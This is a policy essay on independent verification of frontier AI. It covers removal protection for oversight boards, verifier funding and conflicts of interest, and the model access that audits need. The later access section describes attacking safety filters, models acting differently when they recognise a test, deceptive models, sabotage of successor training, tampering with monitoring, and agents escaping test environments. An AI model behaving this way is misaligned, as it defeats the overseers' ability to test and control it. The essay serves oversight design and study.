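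The Election Assistance Commission may be the closest parallel to a licensing system for AI verifiers. It issues voluntary standards for voting machines and accredits the private laboratories that test them. Less than two weeks after *Slaughter*, Trump had removed all its commissioners. *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that career staff could keep daily operations going, but that the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards. The commission's statute requires three members to approve any action. Congress intended that rule to force the parties to cooperate, but it also lets a president stop the commission from making decisions by removing its members.

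A lower quorum would not necessarily be better. If one or two members could act for the whole board, a president could keep only the friendliest ones. A sensible compromise would be to let only a full board adopt new policies, but require staff to keep publishing routine findings even without a quorum.

### What protection a new AI board could still have

A new federal board that could only investigate and report has a much better chance of keeping for-cause protection than one that could order a developer to fix or withdraw a model, which has almost none. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court left open the status of bodies that use no executive power, and cited an earlier ruling that powers of "an investigative and informative nature" may simply assist Congress. This suggests protection for a board whose powers stop at seeing and publishing on the five-step scale of authority.

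The legal footing for a power to demand answers is less clear. Congress could itself require developers to reply to every finding within 60 days, which would leave the board little discretion. But if the board could decide whom to fine for not replying, it would probably be using executive power. A power to see developers' records also carries some legal risk. If a developer refuses to hand them over, somebody has to take it to court, and the justices regard the choice to sue as a core executive power. The Brennan Center explains that the privacy board can obtain a subpoena against people outside the government through the Attorney General. An AI board could use the same route, but it would then depend on an official whom the president can fire.

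The privacy board's appeal may show how far Congress can still protect members of oversight bodies from removal. The board mainly reviews programmes and advises, so if Congress can't protect its members, an AI board with similar duties would struggle to get protection too. But the members could also lose because Congress never wrote the protection into the statute, which would settle very little about whether it could. A new statute should therefore state the permitted grounds for removal, require notice and a hearing, and keep the power to punish developers in a separate agency.

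Congress could also put the board in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, and its head serves a fifteen-year term that only impeachment or a joint resolution can cut short. Such an office can investigate and publish, but it cannot enforce the law, as the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It would also be more exposed to pressure from congressional leaders, who control its budget. States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the federal president, not governors. A state could give an AI agency both strong powers and protected members if the state's constitution allowed it, though Congress could override the state's AI law.

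A legislature that creates an agency with binding powers should also plan for a court striking down its members' protection from removal. In *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law*, the Court removed that protection but left the agencies' powers in place. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in *Slaughter*, wondered whether Congress would have granted such broad powers had it known that presidents would come to control them. Congress can consider that question before it creates an AI agency. It could provide that the agency's powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection, but that would give developers a strong reason to sue. Narrower powers, detailed criteria and a right of appeal seem safer.

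### Money outside the yearly budget

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the usual example of an agency that doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress for its funding. Its director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve pays that amount from its own earnings. Trade groups for payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, which allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law.

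The Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's permanent funding by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the agency may spend it. Congress doesn't have to set an exact sum or vote again every year. It could therefore fund an AI board permanently in the same way. Unlike for-cause protection, this kind of funding is available even to an agency with strong enforcement powers.

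The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that a hostile Congress cannot cut off its funding by refusing to pass a budget. This arrangement did not allow for a head who would decline the money, and after *Seila Law* the president could install one at any time. In February 2025 Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became the acting head and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of a baseline tied to the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses. The administration later argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to pay from, but a federal judge rejected this argument at the end of the year.

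An AI board's statute could partly protect it from political pressure by requiring the Treasury to transfer a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, without waiting for a request. It could also set a minimum number of technical staff. Congress could still repeal either provision, but it would have to do so openly.

### The democratic objection

Some people think presidents should control these agencies because it makes for better government, whatever the Constitution requires. Roberts argues that when one elected person is responsible for the executive branch, voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire." Writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, Caruso complains that officials protected from removal could make policy, bring cases and settle disputes with no meaningful check on their power (*Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*,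 2026). Roberts adds that insulating an agency from the president does not take it out of politics, because it often does what Congress wants instead.

For-cause protection shields a captured member as well as an honest one, which makes William Humphrey an awkward example for its defenders. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey joined the FTC after a failed run for the Senate and had close connections with lumber interests that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. For-cause protection would have kept him in office for years. The same problem matters for AI boards because many of the people qualified to serve have worked for a developer or may want to later.

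Sotomayor replies that presidents had plenty of influence over the FTC even when its members were protected. They chose the chair, shaped the budget, and could remove a commissioner who did the job badly, so the commission's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. She also argues that the Constitution allows for continuity and impartiality as well as accountability, and that without protection an agency can be used to punish enemies and reward friends. Gorsuch has a related worry that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency only to face a new rule from another.

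The objection is strongest when an official decides how much risk from AI the public should accept, because voters should be able to remove whoever makes that choice badly. It is much weaker when an official determines whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or whether a developer ran the tests it claims to have run. Establishing these facts doesn't require an electoral mandate, and voters can't hold a president responsible for a danger they never hear about. The case for protection from political pressure is therefore strongest for officials who investigate and publish, and these are roughly the roles where such protection may still be possible after *Slaughter*.

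### Data protection authorities in the European Union

Every European Union member state must have an independent authority to enforce data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the authority's members may not take instructions from anyone and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Each authority has its own staff and a separate public budget. Authorities can order a company to stop using personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Members of an American agency with comparable powers could no longer have this protection against dismissal.

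Germany argued that democracy required its state governments to keep supervising their data protection authorities. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that there would be enough democratic control without this supervision, because parliaments could still choose the authorities' leaders, define their powers and demand reports from them, and courts could review their decisions.

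Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, began a six-year term in 2008, but the government ended it early when it replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the EU Court of Justice ruled that this was unlawful, partly because a regulator who fears early dismissal may start obeying the government in advance. The ruling came more than two years after Jóri's removal and did not get him his job back. But Hungary could not simply amend the rule it had broken, because the rule was EU law. National legislatures can't easily protect their own rules from amendment in this way, and the EU has not extended this protection to its own AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models and is part of the European Commission.

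### The White House bodies and the FRONTIER Act

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the intelligence director; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The force has no statutory authority or budget, and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, infrastructure operators and others, so it would be unfair to judge it as a regulator. Still, it has less legal footing than the Cyber Safety Review Board had, which was based on an executive order.

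Ferguson's position is the more immediate concern. His commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. He therefore helps to manage the president's relations with two developers while investigating them, and since *Slaughter* the president can fire him from the FTC for any reason. The investigation may be fair, but a developer that dislikes its direction now has good reason to call the White House. METR has far less money and political influence, and would probably gain less by doing so.

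Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board, according to The Straits Times. If he created it by executive order, it would be just as easy to abolish. It is unclear whether the Force has taken its place. If Congress took up the idea, it should choose an odd number of members, because a party-balanced board of ten could split five to five on every difficult question. It should also set terms longer than eight years, and limit the board to investigating and publishing if it wants those terms to protect members.

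The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would write rules and license verifiers, so for-cause removal protection would almost certainly fail in court. The one possible exception comes from *United States v. Perkins* (1886), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect an officer appointed by a department head. The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives has the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary. But in *Seila Law* the Court described this exception as one for officers with limited duties and no policymaking role, which hardly fits someone who writes the rules for a whole industry. The sponsors' November outline, with its Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, gives up this slim chance of protection in exchange for a public hearing and a vote. That is probably a good trade, although the hearing and vote would not protect the official once in office.

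Protecting the licensing process is more realistic than protecting the official who runs it. The July text lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence, such as a misleading plan or a loss of independence from the AI industry. Congress could make that list exhaustive, so that a verifier could not lose its licence merely for displeasing the administration. The text also has expert panels advise on granting and revoking licences. If the panels had to publish their advice before each decision, an Under Secretary acting on White House orders could still overrule them, but would have to give reasons that a court could check.

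## Removing the verifier's financial dependence on the developer

A verifier protected from political interference may still depend on the developer for its income. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, developers currently either invite outside evaluators to examine a model or commission the work and pay for it. Paying evaluators creates a conflict of interest. Unpaid evaluators have less money at stake but still need an invitation to see the next model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that this dependence can pressure evaluators to avoid findings that might lose them access.

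A verifier can usually be lenient without lying, by accepting a tight deadline, leaving an awkward risk out of the scope, or choosing the kinder of two plausible readings of a result. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose a verifier has found a serious problem and is deciding whether to report it or pass the developer anyway. Let q be the added chance of losing the client after a bad report, and F the future fees from that client. Let p be the chance that someone catches a false pass, and L what the verifier would then lose, including fines, other clients and perhaps its licence. A verifier that cared only about money would give the false pass whenever

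q × F > p × L

If q = 0.5, F = $20 million, p = 0.1 and L = $50 million, an honest bad report costs the verifier $10 million on average (qF) and a false pass costs it $5 million (pL), so the verifier is financially better off issuing the false pass. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI. Someone other than the developer could reverse this incentive by assigning the verifier at random, which might cut q to 0.05. A second team could also reverse it by repeating some of the checks, which might raise p to 0.3.

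| Arrangement | Honest bad report costs (q × F) | False pass costs (p × L) | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, few repeat checks | $10m | $5m | Yes |
| Random assignment | $1m | $5m | No |
| Repeat checks | $10m | $15m | No |
| Both | $1m | $15m | No |

On these numbers, random assignment is the more robust of the two remedies. If future fees double to $40 million, a false pass becomes profitable again under repeat checks ($20 million against $15 million) but not under random assignment ($2 million against $5 million). The same happens if the verifier is a small organisation with only $20 million to lose. Its expected loss under repeat checks is then $6 million, less than the $10 million it risks by being honest. This case matters because most specialist AI evaluators are small.

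Nearly every proposal bans developers from paying verifiers more for a good result. This ban changes nothing in the table, because F is the fee for future work, and a developer that pays a flat fee this year can still hire a different verifier next year. Brundage and colleagues make the same point.

In the model, the verifier deliberately weighs its own gains and losses, but bias is often less deliberate. Max Bazerman and other psychologists have argued that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If they are right, changing the incentives might do little, because the auditors already believe they are being fair.

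### The Gujarat trial

A randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether better incentives help. Since 1996 highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire and pay. As formal safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

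Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants subject to private audits in two industrial regions. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
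2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants would get a visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

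Audits under the old system were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the law.

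The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Average pollution from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites. Those sites had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for gross violations.

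The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business, and if the fee were too low, nobody would do the measurements. Some weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. This kind of payment resembles the scheme Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommended for AI, in which the government pays verifiers unless it finds that they missed something.

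How far the result applies to AI depends on the kind of check. A second team can measure the same chimney a fortnight later. It can also rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, provided the developer has kept the same version of the model and its safeguards. But it can't re-measure whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would ask an IVO to judge. For judgements like that, p will stay low however much the government spends on repeat checks, so the case for taking the choice of verifier away from the developer is stronger. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial didn't test whether companies would accept a levy.

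### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

The evidence on credit ratings is less conclusive because agencies were not randomly assigned to issuers, but the market is more like frontier AI, with expert judgements and a few powerful clients. Griffin and Tang (2011), one of two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite, examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The staff who monitored existing ratings judged the securities more accurately than the staff who dealt with new business, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Some of the agency's staff could evidently see the problem, but they did not set the initial ratings.

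Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The model predicts this when F rises, though companies that bring an agency more business may differ in other ways.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the main credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront for reviewing mortgage securities, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer disliked its first opinion and went elsewhere. The agency could still lose the issuer's future business. Two years later, in the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign agencies to rate certain complex securities. The SEC published its study in 2012, but issuers still choose which agencies rate their securities.

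### Sarbanes-Oxley and the limits of independence rules

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep such a risky client, they noted that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron, which filed for bankruptcy that December after admitting it had overstated its profits.

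Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which attacks the auditor's dependence on the client in several places:

- An audit firm may not sell its audit clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems and running their internal audit. The audit committee must approve any other services in advance.
- The lead audit partner and the reviewing partner must leave the account after five years.
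- A firm may not audit a company if the chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on that company's audit at the firm within the previous year.
- A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires and pays the auditor.

The Act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspections raise the chance of catching a bad audit. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, notes that some respondents to its consultation wanted a similar board for AI, which would also rule on auditors' conflicts of interest.

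These rules reduce the auditor's stake in pleasing management, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Congress considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, and three former SEC chairmen testified in favour, but the Act requires only the audit partners to rotate. In 2014 the European Union adopted a rule that generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases. Opponents argue that auditors miss the most when they are new to a company and know it least. Gujarat's three-year limit gives another reason to doubt rotation, because the next plant could still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. Eleven years after Sarbanes-Oxley, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

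The ban on consulting is probably the most useful part for AI, because large consultancies are entering the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that after promising in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, Anthropic teamed up with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help other companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture may do excellent evaluations, but a rule like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley would probably make it choose between the two lines of work.

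Enron also shows a weakness in a popular alternative, capping the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from one client. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks of 10% or 15% from other fields. Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so such a cap would never have applied. The pressure fell on the Houston office and the partner who ran the account. Small AI verifiers, by contrast, would find the cap nearly impossible to meet. A verifier that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and only six companies signed the White House accord, one of them a chipmaker. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold for AI may have to be higher. It might make more sense to let a verifier exceed the cap if a regulator assigned it the client.

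### Section 166 reviews

British financial regulators use private experts in a way that leaves the company less control. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a bank or other regulated firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, accountancy or law firm. The regulated firm pays for the report, but the regulator decides what it must cover and must nominate or approve the reviewer. Since 2013 the regulator has also been able to appoint the reviewer itself and recover the cost from the regulated firm.

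For AI, this would be a modest change with a large effect on q. A reviewer that wants more of this work has to satisfy the regulator, because a developer can't exclude it from the next case. The arrangement also suits one-off questions, such as whether a developer has fixed the weakness that let a model escape its test environment. But a regulator needs some reason to ask for a review, so section 166 is a poor substitute for routine checks.

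The method works less well if the bank can still pick the reviewer and offer it other business. In 2014 New York's financial regulator found that PwC had watered down a report for regulators on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi's dealings with countries under US sanctions. The bank had hired PwC to write the report and pressed it to remove warnings. PwC paid $25 million and agreed to stay out of some consulting work for New York-regulated banks for two years. A regulator that borrows the section 166 model for AI should appoint the reviewer directly and receive drafts at the same time as the developer.

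### Pooled levies and assignment

Developers could instead pay into a common fund that pays the verifiers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund, the AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, could start the fund by bringing in its founding members and providing the first funding. That may be the quickest way to begin, but the developers would still collectively control the verifiers' income. They could also stop contributing, as Meta may do with its Oversight Board.

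A compulsory levy avoids this. The PCAOB is already funded this way. Listed companies must pay most of its budget, with each company's portion based on its market value, and the SEC approves the total. Frontier developers could easily afford a similar levy. A developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's definition of "very large" would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. A 1% levy on that spending would raise $33 million, so three such developers would provide about $100 million. Britain's AI Security Institute, by comparison, has reported annual funding of £66 million.

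A levy alone does not change q if each developer can still choose which verifier the fund pays, so someone else must also choose the verifier. A regulator could draw lots among the verifiers qualified for a given task, which would make it hard for developers or politicians to steer a case to a friendly firm. A verifier appointed for, say, three years without renewal would have time to learn how a developer works and little reason to please it. The developer should not be able to dismiss the verifier during that time without the regulator's consent.

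Assigning verifiers to developers also has drawbacks. Few organisations can test for biological risks, so some lotteries would have only one or two entrants. Developers may also object to sharing verifiers with their rivals because they fear commercial secrets will leak, a concern that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Financial and corporate law firms already deal with this by separating teams and restricting what each may see, but this is harder for a verifier with only twenty staff.

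Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But this incentive stops at the policy limit. An insurer that has agreed to pay at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, and such disasters are the main reason for verifying frontier models.

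### What the AI proposals require

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives has clear rules for the yearly compliance audit. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make any payment depend on the results. The audit report must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit staff. For IVOs, which have the harder and more important job, the text leaves most rules of this kind to regulations that the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report its funding sources, and its lead assessor would have to certify that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. But each developer would still choose its own IVO.

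| | Sarbanes-Oxley and SEC rules | FRONTIER Act, July text | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | Independent directors of the audited company | The developer | No fixed answer; wants alternatives to payment by the developer |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | Banned for compliance audits; left to regulation for IVOs | Banned |
| Shares in the audited company | Banned for the firm and its audit staff | Financial interests banned for compliance auditors; staff conflicts disclosed | Direct holdings banned for lead auditors; others disclose |
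| Consulting for the same client | Mostly banned | Not mentioned | Kept strictly separate from audits |
| Moves between verifier and developer | One-year limit for some senior posts | Not mentioned | Cooling-off periods in both directions |

The bill does include a version of Gujarat's repeat checks, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. These assessments would be more useful if the bill set their frequency and barred the original IVO from doing them, as in Gujarat, where auditors knew in advance that a different team would repeat one reading in five. But the bill also shields licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which makes L smaller by leaving the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a false pass.

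Congress could change how verifiers are chosen and paid without much redrafting. The July text already lets the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them. Fees collected under the same power could pay for assessments, and the Under Secretary could assign the IVO by lot. Under the text, the Government Accountability Office would also report every year on threats to IVOs' independence. These reports would help Congress see whether the rules were working, but only after developers and their verifiers had settled into habits.

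AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. The standard prohibits payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) draws on the forum's work when it says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. A small evaluator can cite a common standard when a developer's lawyers propose worse terms, but the developer can still hire an evaluator that has never adopted it.

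*Frontier AI Auditing* goes furthest on conflicts of interest but does not choose a payment model, because there is so little evidence beyond the Gujarat trial. Its authors, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI models, wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Their caution about which payment model works best is reasonable, but it is a less convincing reason to let developers keep choosing their auditors, since that arrangement has a poor record in several industries.

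### Experts who own shares in AI companies

Verifiers' own staff can also have a financial stake in developers. Developers pay researchers partly in shares, so many of the people best able to examine a frontier model own part of a company that makes one. For illustration, an evaluator with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a bad report cut the company's value by 5%. A levy or lottery would not remove this conflict. Evaluators who own shares in a rival have an incentive to be harsh, because there are so few frontier developers that bad news for one can benefit the others.

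Verifiers would lose a lot of expertise if they excluded everyone with such ties. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers a blanket ban on people with past connections to a developer impractical and undesirable, and warns that cooling-off periods could put off recruits by restricting their careers. Former employees also know where a company's records are likely to be incomplete, which an outsider might take months to discover.

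Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A recent employee of the company could join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. A lead auditor could get around this limit by approving whatever the subcontractor writes. Requiring lead auditors to sign the findings personally gives them some reason not to do this, and has improved results in financial auditing.

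Disclosure is the weak part of this compromise. A reader who learns that an evaluator owns shares in the developer can't tell how much to discount the report. In experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. A better rule would depend on the task. Someone with shares could explain how a training system works or help build a test, but should not decide what the audit covers, how to interpret the results or what the report concludes. For those decisions, the ban should extend to shares in any frontier developer.

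Selling the shares is the cleanest solution, but it is often slow. Many frontier developers are private companies, so former staff may have to wait for a buyback or a stock market listing, and can then face a large tax bill. US law already lets federal officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest defer capital gains tax by moving the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds. Congress could offer the same terms to the staff of licensed verifiers and require them to sell at the first opportunity. The levy could also pay senior evaluators through a cooling-off period after they leave, so that they don't have to choose between a year without income and a job with the developer they just assessed.

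## Securing access to models, records and staff

A verifier that no longer needs a developer's money still needs its cooperation, because the developer holds the models and records and employs the people who can explain them. How much access the verifier should have depends on what it is trying to establish. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the AI safety lab Apollo Research suggests organising the work around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators try to confirm or disprove. A developer might claim, for example, that a filter stops its chatbot from helping people make biological weapons.

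### Testing one claim with more and more access

A verifier that can only query the chatbot can try to get past the filter. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts and they all fail, it can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 0.3% of the time (3 divided by the number of attempts). That still allows up to about 300 successes if people make 100,000 similar attempts, and attacks the verifier didn't think of may work far more often. The verifier also needs a version with the filter switched off to tell whether its attempts failed because of the filter or because the model doesn't know the answers.

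The model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Transluce found that a model's written reasoning sometimes shows this, though less often in newer models. The model's internal states, the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it, may show more. With deep enough access, a verifier can also calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat the safeguards, which is much faster than guessing. The verifier still won't know how the filter performs with real users.

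A verifier needs the developer's records to assess a filter. Logs can show how often the filter has failed since launch and whether it was running on every product. Training records can show whether the developer tuned the filter on the same questions it later used for testing. The verifier can also rerun some of the developer's tests to see whether the developer chose flattering results to publish. But the developer wrote these records and often decides which ones to hand over.

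Interviews help a verifier discover what is missing from the evidence. An engineer might mention that one large customer has an exemption, or that colleagues turn the filter off when it slows the service down. Such remarks are weak evidence by themselves, because people misremember and may be guarded in front of a manager, but the verifier can use them to decide which log to ask for next.

Even if the filter works on the public chatbot, it may be missing from the models that employees use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model arise inside the company, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo points out that such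 testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the example is hard to rebut. To check the filter, a verifier would need to know which internal systems run without it, who can use them and who monitors them, and would have to keep checking as these change.

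### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues set out the standard argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). "Black-box" access means sending inputs to a model and seeing its outputs. The paper recommends adding "white-box" access to the model's inner workings, which allows stronger attacks and lets an auditor retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. It also recommends "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

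The paper left open how much each extra degree of access helps. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was, then compared performance on three tasks.

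The first was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. A larger auditing network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs has little need to look inside.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the auditors by how often they ranked a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score behind each prediction and to the model's internal layers raised the average score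 to roughly 0.7.

The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer, the closest available to the output, added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Auditors with 100 transcripts and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and that layer scored 0.98.

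Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another, and that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. Such rules would address a problem that Tech Policy Press also raises, which is that private companies control most of the data and computing power that outside auditors need. But a developer could misuse the finding by offering a million extra queries instead of internal access in an audit where queries can't replace that access.

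The lie detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lying. They had learned from models instructed to deceive, and even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, some did no better than chance, and extra data often lowered their scores. Better audit methods might achieve more with the same access. For now, a verifier that reports "we examined the model's internal states and found no deception" may have learned very little. The study covered only three tasks, two of them on tiny models, so its numbers are a poor guide to what a frontier audit needs. Its method is more useful because a government institute could repeat it for the tests it runs.

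### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues approach the question from the other end, by asking how much confidence the reader of an audit needs. They propose four levels:

| Level | Time and access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
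| 2. Moderate | Months; some internal access, sample logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
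| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

After a level 1 audit of the biological weapons filter, the auditor could say "we did not get past it in three weeks". After a level 2 audit, it could add that the filter on the public product was the one it had tested, and that the company's own results were repeatable. It would need a level 3 audit to say with much confidence that the company was not running an important model without the filter.

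In January 2026 the paper recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described level 3 as very difficult at the time and level 4 as infeasible. At least at level 2, limited staff time and the developer's reluctance to open its records are bigger obstacles than cost. A million dollars is about 0.03% of the yearly AI spending of a developer that barely qualifies as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

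### Access by consent

The US government gets access to models through agreements with developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

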